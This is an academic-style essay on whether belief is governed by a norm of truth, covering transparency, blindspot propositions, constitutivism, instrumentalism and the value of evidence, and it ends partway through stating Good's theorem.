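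Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof argue that even if the norm forbade us to withhold belief once we have found that *p* is true, we might still fail to form a belief, which needn't involve taking any attitude that the norm could forbid. Similarly, someone who never answers a party invitation has not replied "no" or "maybe". And if withholding is a distinct attitude, as Friedman thinks, then cases like the woman who avoids beliefs about Middle East politics suggest that people can adopt it for practical reasons.

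They also consider McHugh's suggestion that a true belief is a good attitude to have and a false one is bad, with withholding in between. One problem is that we can normally weigh one good against another, so a deliberator could weigh the goodness of a true belief against the distress it would cause. The other is that, on this view, a belief is good only if one has it, so its goodness doesn't help one decide whether to form it. Similarly, a safe-cracker would do well to be skilled at cracking safes, but this doesn't help someone who isn't a safe-cracker decide which evening class to take.

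### Explaining transparency without a norm

If deliberators are committed to reaching the truth, a teleologist can call that commitment an aim and do without the norm. Steglich-Petersen argued roughly this in 2006. Our beliefs may be only weakly regulated for truth most of the time, but when we deliberate, we are guided only by the aim of getting it right, at least as far as we are aware. On this view, weak regulation accommodates the case of the mother, and the deliberator's aim explains transparency.

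The Harvard handout suggests, on Shah's behalf, that it is implausible to think everyone who deliberates has such an intention. But Shah and Velleman themselves distinguish deliberating from idly wondering whether something is true, because an idle wonderer isn't trying to make up her mind. It is hard to see how someone could try to make up her mind whether *p* is true without trying to get it right.

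Toribio reaches a similar conclusion by way of judgment. When we deliberate, we make a judgment, and Toribio follows Christopher Peacocke in holding that a mental action such as judging always involves trying to do something. Nobody can try to do a thing while taking herself to be doing it defectively. Since a successful judgment is a true one, we can't take ourselves to be judging on grounds that have nothing to do with truth. If this is right, transparency comes from the nature of judging, and belief itself can be weakly regulated. (It does require us to aim at truth in drawing conclusions, which Vermaire denies.)

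Toribio also defends the claim that belief is *strongly* regulated for truth. A mechanism can have the function of producing only true beliefs and still fail, so the mother's conviction could be a belief produced by such a failure. The handout's reply, again on Shah's behalf, is that our cognitive mechanisms can't plausibly be malfunctioning every time something other than evidence influences a belief. And Toribio thinks the move from one question to the other might seem immediate even if it depended on an intermediate step, because we are often unaware of the processes behind our thoughts.

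By 2013 Steglich-Petersen preferred a simpler explanation, which doesn't mention the concept of belief. For example, Bob wants to know whether it is sunny on the Costa Brava. One weather service says it is and another says it's cloudy, and he exclaims, "Now I wonder what to believe!" He is still asking about the weather, not about belief. In cases like this, Steglich-Petersen says, the question whether to believe that *p* gives way at once to the question whether *p* is true because they were the same question all along.

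We then only need to explain why nobody can consciously settle whether *p* is true on grounds that she regards as irrelevant to its truth. Steglich-Petersen appeals to a general principle about aims, that we can't do something with a certain aim while aware that it won't further that aim. If a man says he rolls over in bed twice every morning for his health, and also that he knows it does nothing for his health, we doubt that he means both.

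This accounts well for Bob, but less well for the eccentric's offer. When you ask yourself whether to believe that Madrid is the capital of France, you already know that it isn't, so you are asking whether to have the belief. Steglich-Petersen agrees that we can ask such questions, and that answering them never leads directly to a belief. But his principle explains only why the money can't help you decide *what is true*, not why you can't acquire the belief without deciding that. Perhaps forming a belief just is coming to regard something as true, in which case we can learn very little about aims or norms from transparency. *No Epistemic Norm or Aim Needed* (2020) argues that an analysis of conscious reasoning, together with a commonly accepted account of the concept of belief, can explain why we don't believe whatever we want, without appealing to either an aim or a norm.

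Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof keep the correctness standard but deny that it has any normative force in itself. A spanner can fall short of the guidelines for a well-made spanner without anyone having done something they ought not to do. In their view, we endorse the standard for beliefs when we deliberate, that is, we have a positive attitude towards it, so we attend only to truth. But if endorsement is only a psychological fact about us, we can ask why nobody can suspend it for an afternoon in return for a million dollars. Wald's question about norms seems to apply here too.

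### Believers who never ask what to believe

Shah and Velleman accept that toddlers and animals have beliefs, although they lack the concept of belief and so never ask themselves whether to believe something. No one's first beliefs could have come from such deliberation either, because deliberating already requires beliefs about which methods of answering a question are likely to lead to the truth.

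A dog that believes there is food in the kitchen therefore doesn't exhibit transparency. We can't infer from this that its beliefs respond to anything besides evidence, or from our own transparency that they respond only to evidence. If Shah and Velleman are right, we are the ones who apply the correctness standard to the dog's state when we classify it as a belief, and we may do so only if something in the dog already regulates that state for truth to some extent. To find out how well it does so, we would have to look at how the dog's mind works and what shaped it. The same goes for any other agent that forms beliefs without deliberating about them.

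## The norm of truth and the propositions that break it

Normativists hold that a norm of truth necessarily applies to every belief, however well or badly the believer's mind tracks the facts. The norm applies even to beliefs that break it, just as a speed limit applies to a driver who ignores it. If the mother who can't bear to doubt her son is wrong about his innocence, she has a belief she ought not to have.

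Paul Boghossian, Ralph Wedgwood, Nishi Shah and Pascal Engel have all defended versions of this view. Shah inferred the norm from transparency. Wedgwood started by asking what makes a state a belief. According to Raleigh's *Belief Norms and Blindspots*, Wedgwood's answer is that a person's dispositions do, but only if they are rational, and rationality already involves norms.

Raleigh concludes that this "ought" must be peculiar to belief. It isn't a moral "ought", since believing something false might sometimes be morally best. It also can't just mean what you ought to do if you want the truth, because nobody would dispute that.

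### Four versions of the norm

Normativists disagree about what the norm requires. The main candidates are:

- The full obligation: you ought to believe that *p* if and only if *p* is true.
- The "only if" norm: you ought to believe that *p* only if *p* is true.
- The permission: you may believe that *p* if and only if *p* is true.
- The ban on false beliefs: you ought not to believe that *p* if *p* is false.

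The "only if" norm, which Boghossian proposed, is much weaker than it sounds. Bykvist and Hattiangadi (2007), in *Does thought imply ought?*, point out that if *p* is false, it follows only that you have no obligation to believe it. You may still believe it, just as I may eat breakfast even though I have no obligation to. If *p* is true, nothing follows. If we take the norm literally, then, nobody could break it. People who find it attractive probably interpret it as the ban on false beliefs.

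We could also read the full obligation as requiring that our beliefs match the truth, however we achieve this. Bykvist and Hattiangadi object that, on this reading, we can't infer from the truth of *p* that anyone ought to believe it.

### Truths that nobody could believe

As it is usually read, the full obligation requires far too much of us. There are infinitely many truths, and some are too complicated for anyone to grasp. Whiting (2013), in *Truth*, gives the example of a single truth that states the size and mass of every grain of sand on every beach in Cornwall. Most philosophers accept that "ought implies can", meaning that you ought to do something only if you can do it. If they are right, you have no obligation to believe the truth about the Cornish sand.

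Wedgwood suggested limiting the obligation to propositions that a person considers. This deals with both problems, since each of us considers relatively few truths and can't consider one that we can't grasp. But Bykvist and Hattiangadi have a further objection, which concerns short and simple propositions such as this one:

> It is raining and nobody believes that it is raining.

Roy Sorensen called such propositions blindspots. A blindspot can be true, but nobody can truly believe it. "There are no believers" is another. Suppose that rain starts to fall on a small island while its only inhabitant is indoors, and that she considers the proposition about rain. On Wedgwood's version of the norm, this is what happens:

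1. It is raining and nobody believes that it is, so the proposition is true, and she ought to believe it.
2. To believe it, she has to believe both halves, including that it is raining.
3. But then somebody does believe that it is raining. The second half is now false, and so is the whole proposition.
4. Since the proposition is false, she no longer has any obligation to believe it.

This may not violate "ought implies can". If she is confused enough about her own mind, perhaps she can believe the proposition. But she can't believe it while it is true, which is the only time she ought to. Bykvist and Hattiangadi therefore appeal to a stronger principle, that "ought implies can satisfy". If you ought to do something, it must be possible for you to do it while you still ought to. This stronger principle seems plausible, although it is easier to doubt than "ought implies can".

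Without Wedgwood's restriction, the four norms treat the proposition as follows:

| Norm | While it is true and nobody believes it | Once somebody believes it and it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Full obligation | You ought to believe it | You have no obligation to believe it |
| "Only if" norm | Nothing follows | You have no obligation to believe it |
| Permission | You may believe it | You ought not to believe it |
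| Ban on false beliefs | Nothing follows | You ought not to believe it |

Only the full obligation requires something nobody can do. The permission has the odd result that anyone who acts on it ends up with a belief she ought not to have.

### Repairing the obligation

The simplest repair is to exclude blindspots by limiting the norm to propositions that someone could truly believe. Bykvist and Hattiangadi reply that the problem comes back, because the islander could truly believe each half of the proposition about rain by itself. She could truly believe that it is raining. She could also truly believe that nobody believes it is raining, as long as she didn't believe that it is raining. Since both halves are true, she ought to believe each of them. It seems to follow that she ought to believe them together, which means believing the blindspot.

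Podlaskowski (2010), in *Unbelievable Thoughts and Doxastic Oughts*, denies this last step. On his view, two obligations to believe things combine into an obligation to believe their conjunction only if the conjunction is itself truly believable. But if the islander fulfils both obligations, one of her beliefs will still be false. He suggests that we may have to either tolerate this or say that the obligation to believe truths can give way to a requirement of consistency. On the second option, what she ought to believe no longer depends on truth alone.

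Alexander Greenberg defends the full obligation for any proposition about which a person has some attitude, whether she believes it, disbelieves it or suspends judgement. He thinks Wedgwood's restriction excuses people too easily. His example is Diane, who has overwhelming evidence that a friend on her staff is embezzling money but carefully avoids considering the question. She breaks no norm on Wedgwood's version, but she does on Greenberg's, because her glowing reviews of the man's work show that she has some attitude to the question of his honesty.

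Greenberg accepts that people sometimes ought to believe a true blindspot. He argues that this is harmless, because someone trying to comply with the norm would never believe one. If you believe a blindspot, your belief is certain to be false, but if you don't, you might be complying, since the blindspot might be false anyway. He therefore sees no good reason to insist that "ought implies can satisfy". This is a reasonable account of how to live with the norm, but it leaves us with obligations that we should never try to carry out. Whiting also objects to a similar proposal about evidence, and we could raise the same objection about truth. If evidence for a proposition doesn't by itself give me a reason to believe it, it is hard to see how merely having some attitude to the proposition could supply the reason.

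In *The Knowledge Norm of Belief*, Swindlehurst replaces truth with knowledge. He proposes that when you consider a proposition, you ought to believe it if you are in a position to know it, and ought not to believe it if you aren't. You are in a position to know something if you would know it were you to believe it. A simpler norm, that you ought to believe something if and only if you know it, fails because knowing something already involves believing it, so nobody could fail to believe what she ought to. Under Swindlehurst's norm, the islander ought not to believe the blindspot, because it would be false if she believed it and so she would not know it. This seems right.

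One drawback is an unusual logic of "being in a position to know", which Swindlehurst illustrates with an example from Sven Rosenkranz. A bougainvillea in front of you has exactly seven blossoms, and a storm is about to strip them off. Nobody else is around, and you know that you will never count them. You are in a position to know that there are seven blossoms, and also that nobody will ever know there are. But you can't be in a position to know both together, since knowing the first would make the second false. This looks like the same problem as with the two halves of a blindspot. If you consider both propositions, you apparently ought to believe each, but you can't know both.

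A knowledge norm also condemns some true beliefs. The gambler who dreamt that his horse would win, and was right, had a correct belief by the norm of truth, but he was never in a position to know it. Swindlehurst's norm therefore replaces the norm of truth more than it repairs it.

### Permission and its limits

Whiting argues in *Should I Believe the Truth?* that normativists should not have inferred an obligation from the correctness standard. There may be many correct ways to play the *Moonlight Sonata*, and a pianist is not obliged to choose any particular one. Calling something correct implies that one may do it, while calling it incorrect implies that one ought not to. The correctness standard therefore permits us to believe a proposition if it is true, but does not oblige us to.

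The permission avoids the objection about the Cornish sand because there is no principle that "may implies can". To say that I may believe the truth about the sand is only to say that I have no obligation not to believe it. The permission also handles the two halves of the blindspot better, because it is ordinary to have permissions that we can't use together, whereas obligations that we can't fulfil together are a problem. The islander may believe that it is raining, and she may believe that nobody believes it is raining, but it doesn't follow that she may believe both. Likewise, Whiting says, Isabel may marry Caspar and she may marry Gilbert, but she may not marry them both.

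The blindspot as a whole is a harder case. Whiting admitted that there is something "fishy" about a permission if using it means doing something forbidden. Bykvist and Hattiangadi later compared it to an all-you-can-eat restaurant where the waiters explain that you may eat as much as you want only if you don't. In his first paper, Whiting considered limiting the permission to propositions that someone could truly believe, but he later found this ad hoc. He now replies that the permission and the prohibition never apply at the same time, because the blindspot is true only when nobody believes it. This shows that the norm is consistent, but nobody can use the permission.

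Raleigh proposes the norm that you ought not to believe something if and only if it is false. This is equivalent to the permission to believe something if and only if it is true, because you may do whatever you have no obligation not to do. He attributes the oddity to the proposition, not the norm. If I come to believe that it is raining at the moment the rain stops, my belief is forbidden as soon as I have it, and nobody finds that mysterious. A blindspot differs only in that my believing it makes it false. Anyone who notices this can work out that she shouldn't believe it.

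Raleigh also considers forbidding any belief that *would* be false if you held it. This rules out blindspots even while they are true. But he worries about cases of the opposite kind, such as "there is no greatest prime number, and somebody believes that there is no greatest prime number". The whole is false while nobody believes the first half, but becomes true once somebody does. Raleigh objects that the revised norm would let a person become more and more confident of something while it is still false. This seems to me a minor problem only if we care about the finished belief, which will be true, and not about how the person got there.

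Wei (2019), in *The Permissible Norm of Truth and "Ought Implies Can"*, argues that the permission faces the same kind of difficulty as the obligation it was meant to replace. If you may believe only what is true, you ought not to believe what is false. By "ought implies can", you must therefore be able not to believe it. But people with Capgras delusion may be unable to stop believing that an impostor has replaced a close relative. Perhaps none of us can stop believing that time passes, although on some theories of time its passage is an illusion. Wei also mentions the ancient Greeks, whose best evidence suggested that the morning star and the evening star were different bodies. This example is weaker, since a Greek could presumably have suspended judgement.

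Whiting had anticipated this objection, arguing that "ought implies can" excuses us only from what is humanly impossible. Scrooge may be psychologically unable to raise his staff's wages, for example, but that doesn't release him from an obligation to do so. Whiting also doubts that an attitude nobody could give up, whatever the evidence, would be a belief. Wei replies that Whiting is here assuming what normativists are trying to prove, since the attitude might play the same part in someone's thinking and behaviour as a belief does.

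Wei's cases are rare, while everybody fails to believe almost every truth, so the permission is still easier to defend than the full obligation. But normativists say the norm applies to *every* belief. If even one patient with Capgras has no obligation to give up her false belief, then either that claim is wrong or "ought" doesn't always imply "can". Wei adds that normativists could say true beliefs are good without saying that anyone ought to have them.

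### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

Carr argues in *Against the Truth Norm* that the problem of blindspots extends far beyond peculiar sentences, because many ordinary propositions are partly about what somebody believes. Whether I am secretive, for example, depends on what I think and don't tell people.

Carr takes the full obligation to describe an ideal person who believes every truth and nothing else. The objection is that we can't say which truths this person would believe, and it applies even to believers with unlimited minds.

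Suppose the truths I ought to believe are those about the world as it is now, and there is a spider under my desk that I don't know about. Then it is true that there is a spider there and that I don't believe there is. If I believed both, I would have a false belief about myself. So I could only believe what I ought to believe by believing something false.

We might say instead that I ought to believe whatever I would believe if I were omniscient. But if I were omniscient, I would know how to cure cancer and which numbers will win the lottery, and other things about me would be different too:

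- If I kept this knowledge to myself, I would be weirdly secretive and would be letting people die needlessly. I would know this about myself, so I ought to believe it now, although it is false.
- If I shared it, I would know that I was going to tell my mother the winning numbers. So I ought to believe now that I am going to tell her, which is also false.
- If I were omniscient only for an instant, I would have no time to act on what I knew. But I would know that I was about to lose nearly all my beliefs, so I ought to believe that now.

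Carr thinks we can't avoid this by exempting beliefs about beliefs from the norm, because no sharp line separates them from other beliefs, and it would be arbitrary for the norm to cover whether Tom is red-haired but not whether he is secretive.

A defender of the norm could apply it to one proposition at a time. On this reading, I ought to believe that there is a spider, and I ought to believe that I don't believe it, but it isn't the case that I ought to believe both. Carr answers that such a norm can't describe the best overall set of beliefs, and so can't explain why our beliefs ought to be coherent. This is a serious problem for philosophers who think of rational belief as an attempt to get as close as possible to the whole truth.

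This problem is less serious for the ban on false beliefs, since avoiding error doesn't require omniscience. But Carr points out that a person with no false beliefs wouldn't believe that she had any. If her state is the ideal, I ought not to believe that some of my beliefs are false, even though I have very good evidence that some are. Carr allows that this may not be a real problem, because I have false beliefs only if I have broken the norm.

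### When the evidence is misleading

Bradley (2025), in *Contextualism and the truth norm*, describes a man called Bernard who has good reason to think that his glass contains gin, when in fact it contains petrol. Under the full obligation, he ought to believe that it is petrol, and even under the weaker ban he ought not to believe that it is gin. Yet it would be unreasonable for him to believe that it is anything but gin. Some philosophers conclude that truth can't be the norm of belief, because a norm should be able to guide people and Bernard can't follow this one.

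Raleigh replies by distinguishing two senses of "ought". What Bernard *objectively* ought to believe depends on the facts, including those he doesn't know, while what he *subjectively* ought to believe depends on his evidence. We make the same distinction in ethics. If a nurse gives a patient a drug that all the evidence suggests is safe, and it harms him, we can say she did the wrong thing without thinking she was irresponsible. According to Raleigh, we use the norm of truth to evaluate the belief and the norm of evidence to evaluate the believer. The two are connected because a rational person can try to avoid false beliefs only by following her evidence.

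Bradley thinks "ought" has more than two senses, because its meaning depends on which possibilities and goals are relevant in a conversation. A headteacher may say that a pupil ought to believe that Moscow is the capital of Russia. The pupil's teacher may disagree, because the pupil was ill for a month and missed those lessons. Both can be right, since the headteacher is thinking of the correct answer and the teacher of what it would be reasonable for the pupil to believe.

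These replies explain Bernard's case well, but they defend the ban better than the full obligation. Hattiangadi gives the example of a fair coin that has landed out of sight. It is reasonable to suspend judgement about how it landed. But under the full obligation I ought to believe whichever answer is true, so suspending judgement is certain to break the norm, while picking "heads" at random has an even chance of complying. Following the evidence is therefore not always a good way to try to fulfil the full obligation, though it is a good way to obey the ban, since suspending judgement avoids a false belief about the coin.

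Bradley argues that even the full obligation can be defended if it only sets a standard and doesn't give advice. Our inability to meet it is then no objection. But this kind of standard is close to the correctness standard, which many opponents of normativism also accept. And if Carr is right, even a perfect believer couldn't meet it by believing every truth about the world as it is now.

### What is left of the norm

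The ban on false beliefs withstands these objections best. It doesn't require anyone to believe a blindspot or the truth about the Cornish sand, and it doesn't permit anything that it then forbids. Normativists have to read the ban in the objective sense, and because of Wei's cases they may have to allow exceptions or give up "ought implies can".

But someone who believed nothing would obey the ban perfectly. Carr argues that if this were the only objective norm, believing anything would be irrational, because every belief carries some risk of error and suspending judgement carries none. Greenberg similarly objects that such a norm can't explain why we are justified in believing what our evidence supports.

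Raleigh accepts that the ban never obliges us to form a belief. He thinks someone who draws no conclusion from overwhelming evidence is usually making a practical mistake, not a theoretical one. It would be foolish to have no view on whether smoking causes cancer, but fine to have none on whether Antarctica's average monthly rainfall in millimetres is a prime number. But Raleigh says that someone who actively withholds belief because she thinks overwhelming evidence is too weak has a false belief about that evidence, which the ban forbids. Greenberg objects that this assumes we already know how much evidence is enough. If avoiding error were all that mattered, perhaps no amount would be enough.

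Whiting thinks a norm of belief should be this undemanding, and compares beliefs to maps. A map of the London Underground is bad if it puts Waterloo on the Victoria line, but not if it leaves out Chicago. What a map should include depends on what people need it for. If this is right, the norm explains what is wrong with a false belief but gives us no reason to find anything out. That reason has to come from something else, such as a commuter's wish to get to Waterloo.

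## Whether accuracy matters in itself or for what it brings

A commuter who wants to get to Waterloo has an obvious reason to want an accurate map. It is less obvious what is wrong with an inaccurate map that nobody will ever use. Similarly, does it matter if I have false beliefs about the names of ancient Assyrian kings that never affect anything I do or say?

Philosophers disagree about the authority of epistemic norms, such as following the evidence and not contradicting ourselves. Constitutivists say that accuracy matters in itself, because anyone who believes something is already answerable to the truth. Instrumentalists say that we have reason to be accurate because accuracy helps us get what we want. Others think that only the moral and personal values that bear on everything else we do can give us reason to be accurate.

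### Answerable to the truth

Not every norm has authority over the people it applies to. Richard Joyce imagines Celadus, a man forced to fight as a gladiator. Under the rules, gladiators ought not to throw sand in an opponent's eyes. But if throwing sand is his only hope of surviving, and nobody will notice, Celadus has no reason to obey. Charles Côté-Bouchard uses this example to distinguish what a norm requires from what we have good reason to do.

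Constitutivists think epistemic norms are different because none of us can leave this particular arena. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Belief by its nature aims at truth.
2. Following epistemic norms serves that aim.
3. Nobody can be an agent without having beliefs, because plans and intentions depend on them.
4. So no agent can avoid the aim, and every agent has a reason to follow epistemic norms.

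If this works, the nature of belief explains why these norms have authority, so we don't have to accept their authority as an extra, unexplained fact.

Côté-Bouchard argued in 2016 that the constitutivist argument fails whether we take the aim of belief to be a function, a purpose of the believer or a norm. Suppose first that truth is the function of belief. A function does not by itself create an obligation. Torture has a purpose too, and that gives torturers no reason to do it well. A constitutivist could reply that true beliefs are good and torture is bad, but then the reason comes from the value of true beliefs, not their function. Being unable to avoid having beliefs doesn't create an obligation either. If people couldn't help being cruel in certain circumstances, that wouldn't justify their cruelty. And an agent needs only some accurate beliefs, so the argument couldn't show that we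 always have a reason to follow the evidence.

If truth is the believer's own purpose, the argument looks more promising, because many philosophers think our reasons come from our aims. But, as we saw, we acquire many beliefs without any such purpose, and some even against our wishes, as when a man who has recorded a football match to watch later sees in a newspaper that his team lost.

Finally, suppose the aim is a norm. Writing the same number twice in a Sudoku column is incorrect, but I may have no reason to avoid it. Constitutivists could insist that "correct", applied to beliefs, already implies a good reason. But then the claim that belief aims at truth just restates the authority they were trying to explain.

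I think this last point is the hardest to answer. Even if it is right, we might still always have a reason to follow the evidence, perhaps as a basic fact with no further explanation. But constitutivism was attractive largely because it seemed able to do without such facts.

Cowie and Greenberg (2018), in *Constitutivism about Epistemic Normativity*, ask whether we should believe in a constitutive norm of truth. One argument for the norm is that it explains transparency. Critics of Shah and Velleman object that people often break norms they accept. If a defender of the norm agrees that people sometimes knowingly break the norm of truth, then deliberation is only *usually* transparent. Cowie and Greenberg argue that we can explain this without a norm, by saying that beliefs generally respond to evidence and sometimes to other things.

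The defender could say instead that belief is a special case, because nobody can knowingly believe something against the evidence. Cowie and Greenberg answer that David Hume thought he had no reason for his beliefs about the external world but found he couldn't help having them. The example shows that someone can keep a belief they think they have no reason for, but not that anyone can *arrive* at a belief by deliberating while ignoring the truth, which is what transparency rules out.

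A newer argument for constitutivism starts from a difference between the beliefs epistemic norms require and those they forbid. Hanson (2025), in *How to Be an Epistemic Constitutivist (Without Being a Moral Constitutivist)*, takes an example from Adam Leite. I am standing by a door at a convention centre, and everyone who has come out so far has had a dog, so I have excellent evidence that the next person will have one. If I never form that belief because I am thinking about something else, I have done nothing wrong, but I have gone wrong if I am curious about the next person and still don't form it. If I believe a contradiction, however, I have gone wrong whether or not the subject interests me.

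Hanson finds the same pattern in chess. Suppose I ought to move my queen, but the phone rings and I never return to the game. I haven't played badly, because the duty applied to me only while I was playing. By contrast, I can break a rule against a move only by playing. Hanson concludes that epistemic norms likewise belong to the activity of considering whether something is true. We can escape them by not considering the question, but we can't believe a contradiction about it without having considered it.

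This explains the example of the dogs well, but it works less well for beliefs that people don't reach by considering a question, such as the football fan's belief about the score or the mother's conviction that her son is innocent. If the mother never considered whether he was innocent, the norm against wishful thinking apparently didn't apply to her, yet she clearly seems to have broken it. Hanson could reply that having the belief counts as considering the question, but then "considering" covers much more than it did in the example of the dogs.

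Hanson's argument concerns when epistemic norms apply, not why they have authority. A norm of etiquette against wearing flip-flops to a formal dinner might apply to me and still not matter. Hanson thinks epistemic norms do matter, and allows that this may be a basic fact. A constitutivist who accepts this is no longer trying to derive the authority of epistemic norms from the nature of belief, so she doesn't need to answer Côté-Bouchard.

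### Accuracy as a means

Instrumentalists start from the fact that almost everything we do goes better if our beliefs are accurate. To get coffee, it helps to know where the coffee is. They hold that we have reason to follow the evidence because doing so serves our goals. Much of the view's appeal is that science can study facts about means and ends. *Against Universal Epistemic Instrumentalism* describes this compatibility with a scientific picture of the world as perhaps the main motivation for the view.

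The best-known objection comes from Thomas Kelly, who wrote in 2003 that he didn't care whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed. He had no goal that a true belief about it would serve or a false one would frustrate. Yet if he stumbled on strong evidence that Russell was left-handed, he would have strong reason to believe it, the same reason as someone who had gone looking for that evidence. If so, the reason can't depend on having a goal.

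The problem is sharper when a person would rather not know. In Côté-Bouchard's version of one of Kelly's examples, Max has missed the last episode of his favourite series and plans to watch it after work. A colleague who thinks Max has seen it shouts to him that a certain character died. The belief will spoil Max's evening, but he has excellent evidence for it, and it would be strange to say that he has no reason to believe it.

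Instrumentalists have tried to find a goal that Kelly overlooked. Mark Schroeder points out that if Mary wants new shoes, even a false belief about the number of Jupiter's moons might lead to other false beliefs, and eventually to trouble getting the shoes. Michelle Dyke appeals to the goals of the groups we belong to instead of our own. Steglich-Petersen appeals to goals we *ought* to have. On his view, evidence gives me a reason to believe something only if I have a practical reason to find out about it, so I am doing nothing seriously wrong if I ignore the evidence about Russell.

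Hilary Kornblith and Adam Leite emphasise the value of following the evidence as a rule. A person who gets used to ignoring evidence may be unable to follow it when a lot is at stake, so it is better to practise when nothing is. Willoughby (2022) makes this point part of a broader defence in *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, and compares accuracy with health. You may not care about health for its own sake, but you need it for a career, for dancing and for most other things you might want, so "it's healthy" is normally a sufficient reason to eat vegetables, whatever your plans. Accuracy serves even more goals than health does, so reasons to be accurate are very stable, although in principle a person could have none.

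Willoughby thinks Max has plenty of these reasons. For example, if Max refused to believe his colleague, the colleague would feel distrusted. But this has little to do with the evidence, since the colleague might feel just as distrusted if his word were worthless. The appeal to habit is better, because the habit of believing reliable people does serve Max. But a habit can be worth having even if following it on a particular occasion isn't. If Max can't suspend the habit for one morning, that explains why he will believe his colleague, but it doesn't show that he has a reason to.

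Willoughby accepts this conclusion for someone stranger than Max: a man whose only goal in life was to believe that the character survived would have no reason to follow the evidence. Willoughby thinks we feel otherwise because we are used to treating evidence as a reason for everyone, which works well for almost everyone we meet. Kelly's judgement about cases like this would then be an overgeneralisation.

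Müller and Díaz, in *Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference*, tested whether other people share Kelly's judgement. They surveyed 189 Americans and then another 301. Each participant read a short story, such as one about Nancy, who has no desire to know the state beverage of Delaware but is grabbed by the shoulders by a reliable friend, who tells her that it is milk. In both surveys, more than half of the participants rejected part of the set-up. Many insisted, for instance, that Nancy would prefer a true belief about the beverage to a false one. Müller and Díaz left most of these people out of the main analysis. The remaining participants tended to agree with Kelly that Nancy ought to believe the beverage is milk, with an average rating of about 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 7.

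The first survey also asked whether ignoring the information could lead to bad decisions or further false beliefs. People who agreed more strongly that it could were not noticeably more likely to say that she ought to believe her friend, so the verdict doesn't seem to come from thinking about future benefits. Willoughby could reply that people can follow a useful rule without thinking about why it is useful. The best predictor of the verdict was agreement that she *should* prefer to follow the available information. Müller and Díaz take this to favour views like Steglich-Petersen's, but the statement is so close to the verdict that it doesn't explain much.

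Perhaps both sides can accept the most plausible point in Kelly's examples, which is that evidence of Russell's left-handedness supports the conclusion that he was left-handed, whatever anyone wants. It is a separate question whether this support gives someone who doesn't care which hand Russell used any reason to believe that conclusion.

### Doing without special norms for belief

Papineau would say that accuracy does not matter in itself. Doctors have an ordinary moral duty to find out how to cure diseases. We don't need a special norm for belief to explain this duty, just as we don't need a special norm for cars to explain why people ought to drive carefully. A football fan has a personal reason to get his team's fixtures right, and a historian may value knowledge of the past for its own sake. Where no moral, personal or aesthetic value is at stake, as might be true of someone's beliefs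 about the kings of Assyria, Papineau thinks there is nothing wrong with being mistaken.

Papineau gives the example of John, who has an untreatable cancer that is common in his family. He feels well, so he assumes he is healthy and doesn't get tested. The mistake spares him distress and harms nobody. We can still call his belief unjustified, but Papineau compares this to calling a chess move the "best" one when you don't care about winning and your opponent would be badly upset to lose. It doesn't follow that you ought to make the move. If there were a special norm against John's mistake, we would also have to ask how much distress the mistake must spare him to outweigh breaking the norm, and it is hard to see how anyone could answer that.

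Glüer and Wikforss also deny that the correctness of true beliefs implies anything about what we ought to believe. According to Papineau, one of their arguments is that a norm of believing only what is true can't guide us. To apply it to whether it is raining, we must first settle whether it is raining, and by then we already have the belief. Papineau thinks the norm could still guide us indirectly, through advice such as "consult experts", which we can follow before making up our minds. But our reasons to follow this advice are only as strong as our reasons for wanting the truth about the subject.

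*What Does Belief Have to Do with Truth?* (2018) allows evidence to constrain belief without giving belief an aim. Suppose a gravely ill woman comes to believe that she will recover, partly because she wants to and partly because she thinks optimism will help. Her belief seems to aim at recovery, not truth. The evidence still limits what she can rationally believe, since she can't rationally believe that she has *already* recovered. Similarly, the law limits where I can walk, but obeying it isn't one of my aims in walking.

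The comparison with the law shows how something can constrain an activity without being its goal. But it doesn't settle where evidence gets its authority, because we can ask why anyone should believe only what the evidence supports, just as we can ask why anyone should obey the law.

### Justifications and causes

The belief-goal asymmetry is a prediction about what agents will be like as they become more capable. To assess it, we need to know what causes agents to have accurate beliefs, which is a different question from what justifies aiming for accuracy.

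Papineau imagines that you will win a valuable bet if you don't blink when something moves quickly towards your eye, and you know it won't hurt you. You will blink anyway, because evolution has given you a reflex that is usually useful. This explains why you blink, but doesn't show that you ought to. Papineau grants that people may be similarly unable to ignore their evidence, because beliefs evolved to guide action. It doesn't follow that we always ought to follow the evidence, but we can predict that creatures with this history will mostly believe what their evidence supports. Papineau thinks there could be beings otherwise like us who lacked this inclination. The prediction would fail for them even if they had every reason to follow the evidence.

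Even an entirely practical reason can justify an action without causing it. Willoughby describes a child playing his first game of chess against an adult. The child wants to win, so he has a reason to castle early, but he doesn't know that castling exists. Anyone who predicted his moves from his reasons would get them wrong. If he keeps playing and losing, he will probably learn to castle.

Accurate beliefs are useful, so almost any agent has a reason to have them. But their usefulness makes an agent's beliefs accurate only if the agent acts on that reason, or if something like natural selection or learning from failure favours accuracy without the agent having to think about it.

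## How pursuing almost any goal rewards an accurate world model

When an accurate belief is only a means to something else, we can sometimes calculate its worth. Suppose a mining company is deciding whether to drill and thinks it has an even chance of finding ore. Drilling pays 100 if there is ore and loses 60 if there isn't, while not drilling pays nothing. If the company drills without finding out more, it can expect to make 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20.

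Now suppose a geologist offers the company a free test that is always right. The company will drill only if there is ore, so it makes 100 half of the time and nothing the other half. It can expect to make 50, and the test is worth 30.

A less reliable test is worth less. Suppose the test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not there is ore. After a positive result, the chance of ore is 0.8 and drilling is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 60 = 68. After a negative result, drilling is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 60 = −28, so the company won't drill. The two results are equally likely, so the company can expect to make 34. The test is therefore worth 14.

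A test that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing, because the company would drill whatever the result. Even after a negative result, there would be a 0.4 chance of ore and drilling would still be worth 4. But using the test would not leave the company worse off.

### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never has negative expected value for an agent who maximises expected utility. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) explains that Good was answering a puzzle from A. J. Ayer. When we bet on a horse, we would rather use a probability based on everything we know than one based only on who the jockey is. Ayer asked why we should prefer the first, since each may be the correct probability relative to its own evidence.

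To state the theorem, we need to know how much each act contributes to the agent's expected utility through the cases in which an observation has a particular result. For an act *a* and a result *e*, take each hypothesis *h* about the world, multiply the probability that *h* is true and the result is *e* by the utility of *a* if *h* is true, and add up these products. Call the total *V*(*a*, *e*). The theorem is then:

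> Σₑ maxₐ *V*(*a*, *e*) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ *V*(*a*, *e*)

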